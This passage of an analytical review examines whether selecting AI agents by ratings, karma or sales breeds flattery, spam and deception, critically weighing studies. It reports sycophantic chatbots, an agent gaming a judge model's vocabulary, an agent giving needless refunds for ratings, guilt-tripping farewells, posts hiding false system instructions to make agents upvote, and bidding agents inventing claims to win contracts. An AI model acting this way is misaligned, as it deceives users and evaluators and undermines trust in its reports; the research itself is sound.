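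Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable (p < 0.01 for both). They could also choose whether to use the same chatbot in a later conversation, and the researchers carried out that choice for a random 1 percent of people, so it could have consequences. Participants were less willing to reuse the more sycophantic version (p < 0.10). This is weak evidence against the idea that selecting for return visits produces more flattery, but it comes from the measure closest to an actual return visit.

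The kind of task may explain part of the disagreement with Cheng and colleagues. Many of the decisions carried a cash bonus for a correct or profitable answer, so advice that merely confirmed a hunch could cost the user money, which isn't a risk for someone describing a quarrel with a sister.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four variants of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no persona prompt. An "objective" persona put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful, a "soft" sycophantic persona agreed where it could, and a "hard" sycophantic persona agreed even when the user was wrong. They ran each variant through published tests, then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as the four-day week, with one of the variants.

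| Persona | Correct answers after a user pushed a wrong one | Replies accepting the user's framing | Satisfaction compared with objective (five-point scale) | Exchanges per discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 20.3% | – | 3.57 |
| No persona | 59.6% | 50.5% | +0.64 | 3.38 |
| Soft sycophantic | 44.7% | 58.8% | +0.47 | 3.41 |
| Hard sycophantic | 8.7% | 71.6% | +0.52 | 3.28 |

All four variants scored 53 to 54 percent on general-knowledge questions without any pressure, so the prompts had changed how readily the model gave in to pressure but not its knowledge. People were clearly less satisfied with the objective persona than with the other three and found it less respectful. But they didn't rate either sycophantic persona significantly higher than the plain model. The number of exchanges didn't differ significantly either, so an operator who measured engagement by conversation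 length would have had no reason to prefer one variant over another.

With about 50 people per persona, the experiment could easily have missed a quarter-point difference between the plain model and the sycophantic ones. Naveed and Fain also point out that their prompts changed tone along with agreement, so they can't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked the way the objective persona contradicted them.

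These results fit together better when each study's chatbots are compared with commercial models. Cheng and colleagues checked that their approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the chatbot it was compared with was far more critical. The neutral chatbot in Ibrahim's experiments was also probably less agreeable than most commercial models. So people preferred roughly the usual level of flattery to less of it, and when Conlon and Schwardmann or Naveed and Fain offered more, people were indifferent or slightly put off. Biologists call it stabilising selection when middling values of a trait do best. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level users like most.

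The level of flattery is high even before selection. Cheng and colleagues gave eleven models Reddit posts in which the community had found the writer at fault, and on average the models took the writer's side in 51 percent of cases. An operator who starts with one of these models doesn't need selection to obtain flattery, because training has already produced it. Selection on ratings would work against attempts to remove it. If an instruction like the "Not a sycophant" line in OpenClaw's default persona actually worked, a variant with it might well lose to a copy without it.

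The flat part of the curve carries a different risk. If users are equally satisfied with a variant that keeps 60 percent of its answers correct under pressure and one that keeps 9 percent, selection by ratings favors neither. Chance or mutation bias could then move an operator's agents a long way toward the second without changing their scores.

Some users object when they notice flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found complaints in users' discussions of ChatGPT that its praise had become meaningless. About 1.3 percent of the discussions reported a loss of trust for this reason, while other users welcomed the support or compared it to therapy. People who write about a chatbot's flattery aren't a representative sample, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many customers an operator would lose.

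### A judge that liked its own vocabulary

When a language model scores the agents in place of the public, its scores can have biases of their own. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system for reviewing contracts and code that revised its agent's prompt without changing the agent's weights. One language model diagnosed the agent's failures, a second rewrote the prompt, and a third reviewed the rewrite. The system kept the new prompt only if the agent's pass rate on a set of test cases didn't fall.

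In the compliance reviews, the agent had to identify a faulty clause and explain what was wrong with it. A judge model compared the explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge heavily weighted certain standard terms, and the rewriting model produced a prompt that made the agent open every explanation with a fixed passage full of these terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change.

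This is strong evidence that a prompt can gain approval without performing better at its task, but weaker evidence of how often that happens. Wahi's figures come from single runs on test sets of 9 to 100 cases. No listed test set has a size at which both percentages would correspond to whole numbers of cases, so the two rates probably cover different sets of cases. The gain is too large for that difference alone to explain.

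The incident also doesn't isolate the effect of selection. The diagnosis and the rewrite both used the judge's verdicts, so the rewriting model could tailor its changes to the judge's preferences.

Echoing a judge's vocabulary resembles flattery because the agent tells its evaluator what the evaluator likes to hear. The compliance reviews had no customer to flatter, so they can't establish whether judge models also favour agents that flatter customers. Wahi found that judges tended to be lenient toward work that looked good. In one case, a judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to tidy software that would eventually run out of memory and crash, while a human expert gave it 1.

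### Refunds for good ratings

An agent can also start to chase approval without anyone rewriting it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer-service agent that keeps a memory of past cases and their customer ratings. In that memory, refunds went with high ratings, so the agent began offering them to customers who didn't need them. The underlying model stayed the same. The agent had learned correctly from its records that refunds bring high ratings, but the unneeded refunds were against the shop's interests.

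A needless refund is closer to bribery than to flattery, but a satisfaction score encourages both. This was a case of self-revision, because the agent was not competing with other variants. But if an operator cloned the best-rated agent along with its memory, selection would spread a behaviour it had not created.

### What retention metrics have rewarded

Many companies prefer to track what users do rather than ask them for ratings. Companion apps, where people chat with an artificial friend or partner, have the most obvious reason to select variants by how long users spend on the app and how many days they return.

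*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example from the chatbot company Chai Research. The company trained a separate scoring model on signs that a user would keep chatting. The chatbot wrote several candidate replies to each message, and the app sent the highest-scoring one. This method, called best-of-n selection, did not change the chatbot's own weights. In live tests on groups of 10,000 new users a day, it lengthened the average conversation by up to 70 percent and raised retention by more than 30 percent.

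So selecting among a fixed model's outputs can bring people back, at least with the small models of 2023. The experiment doesn't show why they came back. Irvine and colleagues didn't measure flattery, and the winning replies may have been funnier, more romantic or longer. The selection was also between single replies, and it used a scorer that the company had trained on a large volume of user data. Most operators of a few agents don't have that much data.

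De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, collected 1,200 farewells from popular companion apps. In more than a third of them, the chatbot responded to the user's goodbye with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, these tactics increased activity after the goodbye, such as sending further messages, by up to 14 times compared with a plain farewell.

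The increase came from people staying out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, and the same tactics made them more likely to say that they would stop using the app. An operator who selects on session length would therefore tend to keep a variant that tries to stop users from leaving, while one who selects on return visits a month later might drop it. The figure of 14 times is also measured against a low base, since most people who say goodbye to a chatbot leave.

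Making users feel guilty for leaving is emotional pressure, but these farewells don't count as flattery because they contain no undeserved praise. The study also didn't establish how the apps came to use them. A company may have written them into a prompt, trained the model on engagement, or used a model that had picked up such lines from fiction. The experiments show that one engagement metric would reward the behaviour. This is necessary for selection to spread it, but far from enough to show that selection did.

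### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a company choosing a flattering variant is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become excessively agreeable. The company described what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Training produced this variant, and no operator could have made the same change by editing a prompt. OpenAI had changed how it trained the model in several ways, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

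The decision to release the update, however, was a choice between two finished variants, which does resemble what operators do. The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its release checks, so it had only these impressions to weigh against the favourable results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

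The case shows that a real A/B test can favour a variant that flatters too much, even at a firm with far more data and staff than most operators have. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which extra flattery brought no benefit. Users in the test may have liked other improvements in the same update, or the flattery may have become annoying only after longer use or once people began to share examples of it. OpenAI's account doesn't separate these explanations. GPT-4o also flattered users before this update. The November 2024 version that Cheng and colleagues used already told people they were in the right when Reddit's users disagreed.

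### Measured and inferred links

The chain from approval to flattery has at least four links, and the evidence for them is uneven.

Researchers have directly measured the first link, from prompts to flattery. Prompts alone can make the same model far more or less flattering. In Naveed and Fain's pressure test, the rate fell from 82 to 9 percent. The second link, from flattery to approval, has been only partly measured. People prefer an agent that sides with them to one that is critical or neutral, but there is no good evidence that they prefer one that flatters more than current models already do.

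Most of the evidence for the third link, from stated approval to actual return visits, consists of stated intentions to return. Chai's tests recorded actual retention and the sycophancy experiments measured flattery, but neither measured both flattery and voluntary returns. An operator with an A/B testing service could test this link in a few weeks by randomly assigning users to a flattering or a neutral prompt and counting how many come back. Companies may well have done so privately.

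The fourth link, the build-up of flattery over many rounds of copying and rewriting, is the least certain. Wahi's system shows that one rewrite can exploit a judge, and the arithmetic markets show that the effects of selection can accumulate over 25 rounds, but nobody has combined human ratings, a fixed model, repeated copying and a neutral line in one experiment. Given what people prefer, blunt agents would most likely become about as flattering as ordinary chatbots within a few rounds, and ratings would then stop rewarding further increases. Flattery would escalate beyond that point only if the metric rewarded something other than satisfaction or the rewriting model had a bias of its own.

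## Whether selection by karma, views and followers produces spam

A satisfaction score measures how users felt about a conversation, but karma, views and followers also depend on how much an agent publishes. An operator who selects on these metrics could therefore end up with spam even if readers dislike it. The risk depends largely on whether the operator compares totals, which can grow with each post, or averages.

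### Totals and averages

Suppose one agent posts 5 times a day and earns 4 net votes per post, while another posts 100 times a day and earns 0.5 per post. Karma adds up net votes, so their daily totals are

5 × 4 = 20

100 × 0.5 = 50

The second agent wins on total karma, but loses on karma per post by eight to one.

An extra post raises an agent's vote total if it gets more upvotes than downvotes and doesn't take votes from the agent's other posts. It raises the agent's average per post only if it scores above the current average. Selection on totals therefore favours more posting until another post would add nothing, while selection on averages starts to disfavour it much sooner.

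Competition for attention adds to the pressure. Imagine ten agents that each post 5 times a day and share 200 votes, spread at random over all their posts. Each gets 20. If one of them moves to 100 posts a day, there are 145 posts in all, and its total rises to

200 × 100 / 145 ≈ 138

The other nine fall to about 7 votes a day each. Once all ten post 100 times a day, each gets 20 votes again, and readers have twenty times as many posts to read. An operator who then went back to 5 posts a day while the others kept posting 100 would get about 1 vote a day.

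Views add up as votes do. Followers differ a little because a reader can follow an account only once and can unfollow it if it posts too much. Selecting on followers would still favour frequent posting at first, but the gains from posting more would shrink and might reverse.

Luck can distort averages. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) covers 1.3 million Moltbook posts, which had a mean of 2.4 upvotes, a median of 0 and a maximum of 7,858. One hit can put an agent with five posts far ahead of better agents, so an operator comparing averages needs a minimum number of posts per variant.

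The chance of a hit also gives operators a reason to have their agents post more. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the top 10 percent of Moltbook posts took 96.64 percent of upvotes. If one post in 1,000 becomes a hit, an agent that posts 5 times a day has a 0.5 percent chance of a hit each day, and an agent that posts 100 times a day has a 9.5 percent chance.

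### When limits and downvotes reverse the order

A platform can change which agent wins on total karma by capping posts or by making bad posts cost something. In the first example, the high-volume agent needs more than 40 posts a day to beat a total of 20, so any lower cap reverses the order. Downvotes reverse it without a cap if they cost that agent more than 0.3 extra votes per post. Weaker measures can also work together:

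| Rule | 5 posts a day | Up to 100 posts a day |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 20 | 50 |
| At most 48 posts | 20 | 24 |
| 0.1 extra downvotes on each high-volume post | 20 | 40 |
| Both of these | 20 | 19.2 |
| At most 24 posts | 20 | 12 |

Downvotes are too rare on Moltbook to have much effect. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 19,340 downvotes and 3,156,630 upvotes on posts, so downvotes made up about 0.6 percent of votes. They put the usual share on Reddit at 10 to 20 percent. Moltbook posts averaged about 0.015 downvotes each, a twentieth of the 0.3 needed in the example.

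Caps have more effect. From 8 February, Moltbook limited agents to three posts and twenty comments in their first 24 hours. The average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0, almost entirely because new agents commented less. Posts per new agent barely changed, from 3.78 to 3.57, so most newcomers hadn't been posting heavily before the cap. The later average is still above three, which suggests that enforcement was incomplete or that the researchers and the platform counted the first day differently.

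### What earns karma on Moltbook

One account in the data of Zerhoudi and colleagues closely resembles the high-volume agent in the example. Its comments were near-duplicates, and the classifier labelled 22,447 of its posts and comments, or 35 percent, toxic, manipulative or malicious, which implies about 64,000 items in all. The account collected 7,604 upvotes and 17 downvotes, while the average author in the sample had about 75 upvotes on roughly 82 items. If the vote counts cover everything the account wrote, it received about a hundred times as many upvotes as the average author, but only about an eighth as many per item.

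Chen and colleagues found that longer posts get more upvotes on average, with 1.4 in the shortest quarter of posts and 3.5 in the longest. An agent that writes short posts can therefore match the total upvotes of one that writes long posts by posting 2.5 times as often, which is easy for a language model. Length is also a poor predictor of the votes on any single post. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.063 between word count and upvotes, so length accounts for about 0.4 percent of the variation.

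Upvotes also vary with a post's subject. Philosophical posts got 1.58 times as many upvotes as others in Wieczorek's sample, after allowing for the number of comments. In *When Agents Talk*, which looked only at posts with more than 50 comments, a group about consciousness and subjective experience averaged 101 upvotes, while a group of introductions by new members averaged 3 and a group of repetitive automated posts averaged 6. The automated posts averaged 733 comments, so an operator who selected on comments would have had much less reason to drop them than one who selected on upvotes.

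This doesn't show that agents with more karma got it by posting more. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no correlation between an agent's karma and its activity (0.050), and the agent with the most karma, about 235,000, had only four posts. They conclude that the platform or someone else allocated karma to such accounts. Vote manipulation is another possibility. In either case, an operator who copied the top-ranked agents would be selecting agents whose posts hadn't earned their rank.

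Extreme accounts like these also make ordinary correlations unreliable. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no correlation between karma and followers (0.001), while *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found a moderate one (0.43). A few accounts with enormous karma and few followers could explain the difference. Rank correlations are less sensitive to such accounts, and *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found one of 0.483 between an author's karma and the upvotes on a post. Part of that correlation is circular, because the votes on a post count toward its author's karma.

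### Whether agents respond to votes

An agent might also change its own behaviour after a success (self-revision), but two studies of Moltbook have conflicting findings on whether this happens.

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the behaviour of about 45,000 agents with positive karma before and after each agent's most upvoted post. Agents with the most karma made about 60 percent of their posts after that one, compared with about 35 percent for agents with a karma of around 5. Feng and colleagues conclude that upvotes lead popular agents to post more.

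These shares need a baseline. If votes landed at random on an agent's n posts, the top post would be equally likely to be in any position, and the expected share of posts after it would be

(n − 1) / 2n

The formula gives 33 percent for three posts and 38 percent for four, so the 35 percent is about what agents with that many posts would show if they ignored votes completely. The formula never gives more than 50 percent, so it can't explain the 60 percent, but timing might. The measure counts posts rather than posts per day, so an agent that posted steadily for thirty days and had its best post on day ten would have published two-thirds of its posts afterwards. Such a pattern is likely because early posts had longer to collect votes.

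Feng and colleagues also measured how closely agents' posts matched their stated personas, using a model that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. Of 9,214 agents, 71 percent moved away from their persona after their top post, and the average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256. The study had no comparison group, such as the same agents before and after a randomly chosen post. They also report that similarity declined over agents' first seven days in general, without reference to votes. More than half of the posts in the collection were automated commands for creating a cryptocurrency token, and an agent whose operator switched it to these commands after an early success would show the same fall in similarity.

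Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, ran a test with a better baseline. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive blocks of, for example, ten, and picked out the top and bottom 30 percent of each block by net votes. Then they measured whether the next block moved toward the successful posts and away from the unsuccessful ones:

net progress = (change in distance from the bottom posts) − (change in distance from the top posts)

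If the next block is 0.01 further from the bottom posts and 0.02 closer to the top ones, net progress is 0.01 − (−0.02) = 0.03. An agent that learned from votes would have a positive net progress score. The scores centred on zero for meaning and for wording, and looked almost the same after the researchers shuffled the votes among each block's posts.

The shuffled comparison makes this null result more convincing than the before-and-after figures in *MoltNet*. It could still miss small effects, because most posts get few votes and the "top" posts in a block of ten may have won by only one or two votes. It also tests what agents write, not how often.

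A simple explanation is that the agents' instructions didn't tell them to check replies to their own posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of the checklist that agents fetch from Moltbook and found no such step until about 1 March, after both studies had finished collecting data. An agent that never looks at its results can't learn from them, although its operator still can.

### Provocation under a per-post metric

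When a model's prompt includes the results of its earlier posts, its later posts can change quickly. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Pan, Jones and colleagues had a language model write a tweet, measured its simulated engagement, put the earlier tweets and results back into the prompt, and asked for a more engaging version. Over repeated rounds, engagement rose, and so did toxicity as scored by an automated classifier, although nobody had asked for toxic posts and the model's weights never changed.

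This too is self-revision, with simulated readers and models that are now old. But the loop closely resembles an operator pasting last week's figures into a prompt and asking for better posts. It also used engagement per tweet, so the pressure was on each tweet's content, and posting more often would not have helped.

The news site Upworthy provides a human precedent. For years it tested several headlines for the same story on random groups of visitors. In *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analysed more than 22,000 of these experiments, which covered about 105,000 versions of stories, 370 million impressions and 5.7 million clicks. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent, and positive words lowered it.

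That effect is too small for a single test to detect. The average click rate was about 1.54 percent, and distinguishing it from a rate 2.3 percent higher would take roughly 1.9 million impressions per headline, but the average version got about 3,500. An editor who picked the winner of each test would mostly have been selecting for luck and larger differences between headlines.

Selection can still act on a difference that nobody notices. If an operator copied headlines in proportion to their clicks, a 2.3 percent advantage would double the odds of the more negative wording about every 30 rounds, other things being equal. An operator who switches from selecting on totals to selecting on averages per post may therefore get fewer but more provocative posts. However, people wrote Upworthy's headlines, and the study measured which wording got more clicks without tracking headlines over repeated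 rounds of copying. Its findings are also about negativity, not spam.

### Spam that operators configured

Operators deliberately produced the clearest spam on Moltbook. *When Agents Talk* documents two campaigns on 31 January 2026, totalling 7,179 posts. Both used the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman, and 10a Labs thinks a single operator probably ran them. The first campaign's 5,295 posts repeated an offer of "Karma for Karma". It began with one test post in the early morning, followed by 199 posts in one minute that afternoon and then 4,999 in another minute. The second campaign hid false system instructions in its posts to get other agents to upvote and follow.

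The operator tried several versions of the text, which looks a little like variant testing, but nothing in the record indicates that the operator chose a version by its score, and the largest burst came only 17 minutes after the burst of 199. Karma was apparently the motive, and it could be one because it adds up across posts. The posts came from a script, so no population of agents had to evolve toward spam.

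Payment for each post produced far more spam. Outside developers created a scheme called MBC-20, in which an agent publishes a short command and receives cryptocurrency tokens. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) explains that a separate website reads Moltbook's posts and credits the tokens to the agent that posted. The payment depends on the number of valid posts, regardless of votes. According to Feng and colleagues, these commands made up 57.2 percent of all posts in the site's first month. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 of them, 96 percent of that day's posts.

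Other agents objected to the scheme. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing it in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, and 305 of them were complaints. But a written complaint doesn't reduce the tokens, or even the karma, earned through the scheme.

MBC-20 comes closer to selection than the January campaigns do. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found the same command posted 2,411 times under 136 agent names, so the text was being copied. The scheme spread as operators configured their agents to take part, but they could read what it paid and decide to join. None of the Moltbook collections records which configurations operators tried and dropped, so we can't tell whether any operator found the commands by comparing scores.

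The number of operators is also unclear. *Agents in the Wild* infers that a few people ran many of these agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99.99 percent of the X (formerly Twitter) accounts linked to Moltbook agents had exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. That doesn't follow, because one person can open many X accounts. Nearly all the linked accounts had a default picture, and their median number of followers was zero.

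The platform can also raise or lower posting. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote its checklist and told agents not to post just because time had passed. Posts per day fell by 48 percent, from 33,868 to 17,616. The data cover only four days after the archived copy of the new version, and other instructions changed at the same time. Even so, a researcher who saw this drop without reading the checklist could easily have attributed it to selection.

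To tell whether selection produced spam, an operator would need a record of each variant's posting schedule, score and parent. Selection produced it if schedules became busier over several rounds because busier variants scored higher, and schedules didn't change the same way in a comparison line whose variants were chosen without regard to score. If the first version already told the agent to post every minute, the spam came from the operator's instructions. No public study has tracked agents this way.

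### Payment for posting on X

X had a similar problem with apps that rewarded people for posts about cryptocurrency projects, usually with points or tokens. In mid-January 2026 its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that X would no longer allow apps that pay users to post. He blamed them for a lot of AI-generated junk and reply spam, and said X had revoked their API access. Kaito, one of the best-known of these apps, then said it would close its reward programme.

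Bier was explaining his own company's decision, and he gave no counts of automated replies before and after it. His statement does fit what happened on Moltbook, where paying for posts drew automated posts. X's remedy was to cut off the apps' access to its data rather than to delete spam. The apps needed that data to see who had posted and how much to pay them, so X removed their means of measuring posts as well as the reward.

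### When penalties make spam lose

Deleting posts makes spam lose if the agent also loses the votes on them. In the first example, the high-volume agent's 50 votes fall below 20 once the platform removes more than 60 percent of its posts. Chen and colleagues found that Moltbook had removed 89 percent of the posts they had collected for 9 February. At that rate, the agent would be left with 5.5 votes.

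But most of the deleted posts were token commands from agents that weren't working for karma. A penalty has to reduce whatever the operator is counting, and if the outside website had already credited the tokens, the operators may have lost nothing when the posts were deleted a few days later.

Written rules had a weaker effect. On 14 February, Moltbook added an instruction not to post cryptocurrency promotion in its largest community. Such posts fell by 83 percent there, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but total posting was also falling, so their share fell only from 40.5 to 35.7 percent. In the week after 25 February, when the site loosened its rules on following and introduced maths puzzles to verify posts, their share had risen to 53.1 percent.

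Bans could work better than either. Suppose every post carries a 1 percent risk of a permanent ban. An agent then publishes about 100 posts on average before it loses its account, however fast it posts. Over that lifetime, an agent that gets 4 votes per post would collect about 400 on average, and one that gets 0.5 would collect about 50. Selecting on total karma would then favour the same agent as selecting on karma per post.

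This holds only if the operator can't easily start again with a new account. If replacements are free, the high-volume agent still collects 50 votes a day across all its accounts, despite losing about one account a day. The slower agent would come out ahead only if the operator were willing to give up about 32 votes or more to avoid each replacement. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, registering an agent on Moltbook takes one request to the site's server, after which a person verifies the agent through email and a post on X.

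## Whether selection by sales and contracts produces deception

Upvoting is free, but a buyer spends money and may want it back after discovering a lie. Selection by revenue therefore favours deception only where lying brings in more money than its discovery costs. That depends on what buyers can check and on which costs the operator counts.

### When a false claim pays

Buyers can check some claims before they pay, such as the colour of a chair in a photograph. They learn about others only through use, such as how long a battery lasts, and they may never find out whether a shirt is really organic cotton. A lie that the buyer can check first will usually lose the sale. Any other lie pays if

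gain from the lie > chance of discovery × cost of discovery

Suppose an honest sales agent sells to 10 of every 100 visitors and makes $20 on each sale. A variant that invents a feature sells to 15. Each time a buyer discovers the lie, the operator loses $30 through the refund, fees and a bad review. If d is the chance of discovery and nobody buys twice, 100 visitors bring in

honest: 10 × 20 = 200

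deceptive: 15 × (20 − 30d) = 300 − 450d

If 10 percent of deceived buyers find out, the deceptive variant makes $255 and wins. The honest variant wins only if more than about 22 percent find out.

Repeat customers change the result. Suppose a satisfied buyer has an 80 percent chance of coming back after each purchase. Such a customer makes 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 purchases on average, so the honest agent's ten customers are worth 10 × 5 × 20 = $1,000. Deceived customers leave for good once they find out. With a 10 percent chance of discovery at each purchase, their chance of coming back falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and their average number of purchases to 1/(1 − 0.72), or about 3.57. The deceptive variant then brings in

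15 × 3.57 × (20 − 3) ≈ 910

Honesty now wins, and it would do so at any chance of discovery above 8 percent.

But an operator who compares variants on their first week of sales sees $300 for the deceptive variant and $200 for the other in both cases, because the refunds and lost customers come later. If the operator copies variants in proportion to those sales, the deceptive one has a selection coefficient of 0.5 and grows from 1 percent of the agents to half of them in about 11 rounds. If the operator waits and copies variants in proportion to everything the repeat customers spend, the ratio of deceptive agents to the others falls by about 9 percent per round.

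### What a false claim gains

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, measured how strongly false claims attract language models acting as buyers. Four models chose between an honest product listing and one for the same product with invented features added. When the false listing had a single invented feature, Gemma-3-27B picked it least often, 80 percent of the time. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it at least 95 percent of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B nearly always.

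These buyers couldn't check claims and weren't spending their own money, so people may well be harder to fool. An extra feature would probably have attracted the buyers just as much if it had been real, but a seller can add one most easily by lying.

Yang and colleagues also had the four models write listings as competing merchants, using real catalogues. Each merchant saw only some of a product's attributes and could add others. Under pressure to win at all costs, and with no instruction to be honest, 82 to 99 percent of the attributes they added were false. Six honesty instructions lowered this to between 43 and 93 percent, depending on the model and the wording. A warning about damage to the seller's reputation worked best for GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini. A fixed model's honesty can therefore vary considerably with its prompt.

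Some of the merchants then faced a penalty, in which complaints lowered their reputation and so reduced their sales. This alone barely changed their listings. They invented much less only when they also received a note, after their score fell, with an instruction to reconsider what might have caused the loss. The share of false additions then dropped by 17 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. An operator who dropped variants with falling sales would drop the ones that lied most, even if no variant connected its lies to the lost sales. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, because they didn't copy or replace any merchants in their market.

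*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) tested whether a sales agent that lies more also sells more, using three-round conversations with a fixed buyer agent. When the agent was given different personality prompts, the results on the frontier with higher sales scores had lower honesty scores. This is limited evidence of a tradeoff, because a frontier contains only results that no other result beats on both scores, so one score must fall as the other rises. The relationship across all the prompts could be much weaker. Better evidence comes from steering the model directly toward honesty, which made it worse at selling.

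### Fifty contests for contracts

The most direct study of contracts is *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the bidding experiment that Pilgrim and colleagues cite. It sets up 50 scenarios in which two agents compete for one client's business. In its example, a clothing brand wants an online shop for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder is a junior developer who could do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days. The other is a senior developer who needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500. The client can't see these profiles and has to choose based on what the bidders write.

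GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor, which compared each statement with the bidder's profile and counted the false claims. After a session, each bidding agent learned whether it had won and received the client's feedback. It then analysed the result and rewrote its strategy once, while the model's weights stayed the same.

In the main condition, the prompt told agents to highlight their strengths and persuade the client, without mentioning deception. All six models won more contracts after the revision, and all six also made more false claims:

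| Model | Contests won | Contests with a false claim | False claims per contest | Turns with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% to 48% | 94% to 98% | 3.46 to 3.92 | 64% to 78% |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% to 44% | 88% to 94% | 3.62 to 3.74 | 52% to 68% |
| Grok-4 | 10% to 40% | 86% to 90% | 3.26 to 3.64 | 36% to 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% to 36% | 90% to 96% | 3.06 to 3.54 | 54% to 70% |
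| Kimi-K2 | 2% to 32% | 88% to 92% | 3.54 to 3.78 | 44% to 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% to 20% | 84% to 92% | 3.02 to 3.42 | 40% to 60% |

In another condition, the prompt explicitly allowed agents to misrepresent themselves. Win rates rose from 0–12 percent to 24–56 percent, and deceptive turns increased for every model.

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges spontaneously under competition and is the strategy that wins. Their figures support a weaker claim.

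### Whether the lies won the contracts

Before any revision, at least 84 percent of contests contained a false claim, so competition and reflection can only have added to deception that was already present. Averaged over the six models, false claims rose by only about a tenth, from 3.3 to 3.7 per contest, while the win rate rose from 6 to 37 percent. DeepSeek had the largest increase in deceptive turns and the smallest increase in wins.

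The agents had read the client's feedback, so their revised lies may have been better tailored to the client. But the agents may also have improved their pitches in other ways, such as by answering each of the client's requirements. Before revision, agents with permission to deceive made more false claims than agents without it, but hardly won more often. Removing the false claims from the revised pitches and rerunning the contests would help separate these explanations.

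The low starting win rates are puzzling. The client was told to name one of the two bidders, so their win rates should add up to 100 percent, and in the contests with several rounds they do. In the contests where each bidder sent a single message, the first bidder won 6 percent on average and the second 2 percent, and the paper doesn't explain what happened in the rest. Perhaps the client turned down both bidders. If the client always chose one, two equally good bidders would each win half the time, so the 48 percent that GPT-5 reached may be less impressive than the climb from 6 percent suggests.

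The "before" figures also match the single-message results exactly, although the revision procedure calls for five-round sessions. Without revision, the first bidder already won 16 to 80 percent of multi-round contests, depending on the pairing. If the "after" figures come from longer sessions, part of the gain comes from the change of format.

The share of deceptive turns has a similar problem. When each bidder sends only one message, the share of turns with a false claim must equal the share of contests with a false claim. For GPT-5, the figures were 64 percent of turns and 94 percent of contests. The share that rose from 64 to 78 percent therefore can't be exactly what the paper's formula defines, and the number of false claims per contest is the safer measure.

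GPT-4o served as both client and auditor, but this is less of a concern because human experts largely agreed with its judgments. Two experts reviewed 50 sessions and agreed with its choice of winner 96 percent of the time. They also largely agreed about which turns were deceptive. Some of what GPT-4o counted as deception may be harmless, though. For example, a senior developer who offers to build the shop for $5,000 contradicts a profile that sets a minimum of $6,500, but a human contractor might call that a discount.

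The client's instructions are a bigger limitation. They told it to consider whether a bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements, but gave it no way to check the promise or punish a broken one. In the payoff condition, the chance of discovery was zero. In the online shop example, neither bidder could truthfully promise both the price and the deadline. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what these agents do when lying carries no penalty and an honest bid can't satisfy the client, but poor evidence about markets with refunds and reviews.

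The experiment also tested self-revision rather than selection, so the whole change would count as rewriting in the Price equation. In a smaller test where the agents had permission to deceive, their reflections show Gemini deciding to deceive in 80 percent of turns and Qwen in 60 percent, which is unusually good evidence of intent.

Ying and colleagues also call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy". In biology, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if a rare alternative can't spread once nearly everyone follows it. To test this, they would have had to place a few honest bidders among many deceptive ones and run repeated rounds of copying. A single revision by one agent can't establish that deception is stable in this sense.

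### Advice to be honest

The smaller test used Gemini, Qwen and Kimi on ten of the scenarios, with three runs each. Before the agents revised their strategies, some were advised to win at all costs and treat ethics as secondary. Others were advised not to lie, because being caught would ruin their reputation.

Agents given the honest advice also won often, and Gemini won every contest, but they still made false claims. Gemini and Kimi made 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per contest after this advice, compared with about 3.7 after a revision without advice. These claims were concentrated in fewer turns, about 40 percent of turns. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as greater rhetorical effort, although they define it as a count of deceptive claims. The test therefore compares two kinds of deceptive bidder and can't show how an honest one would have done.

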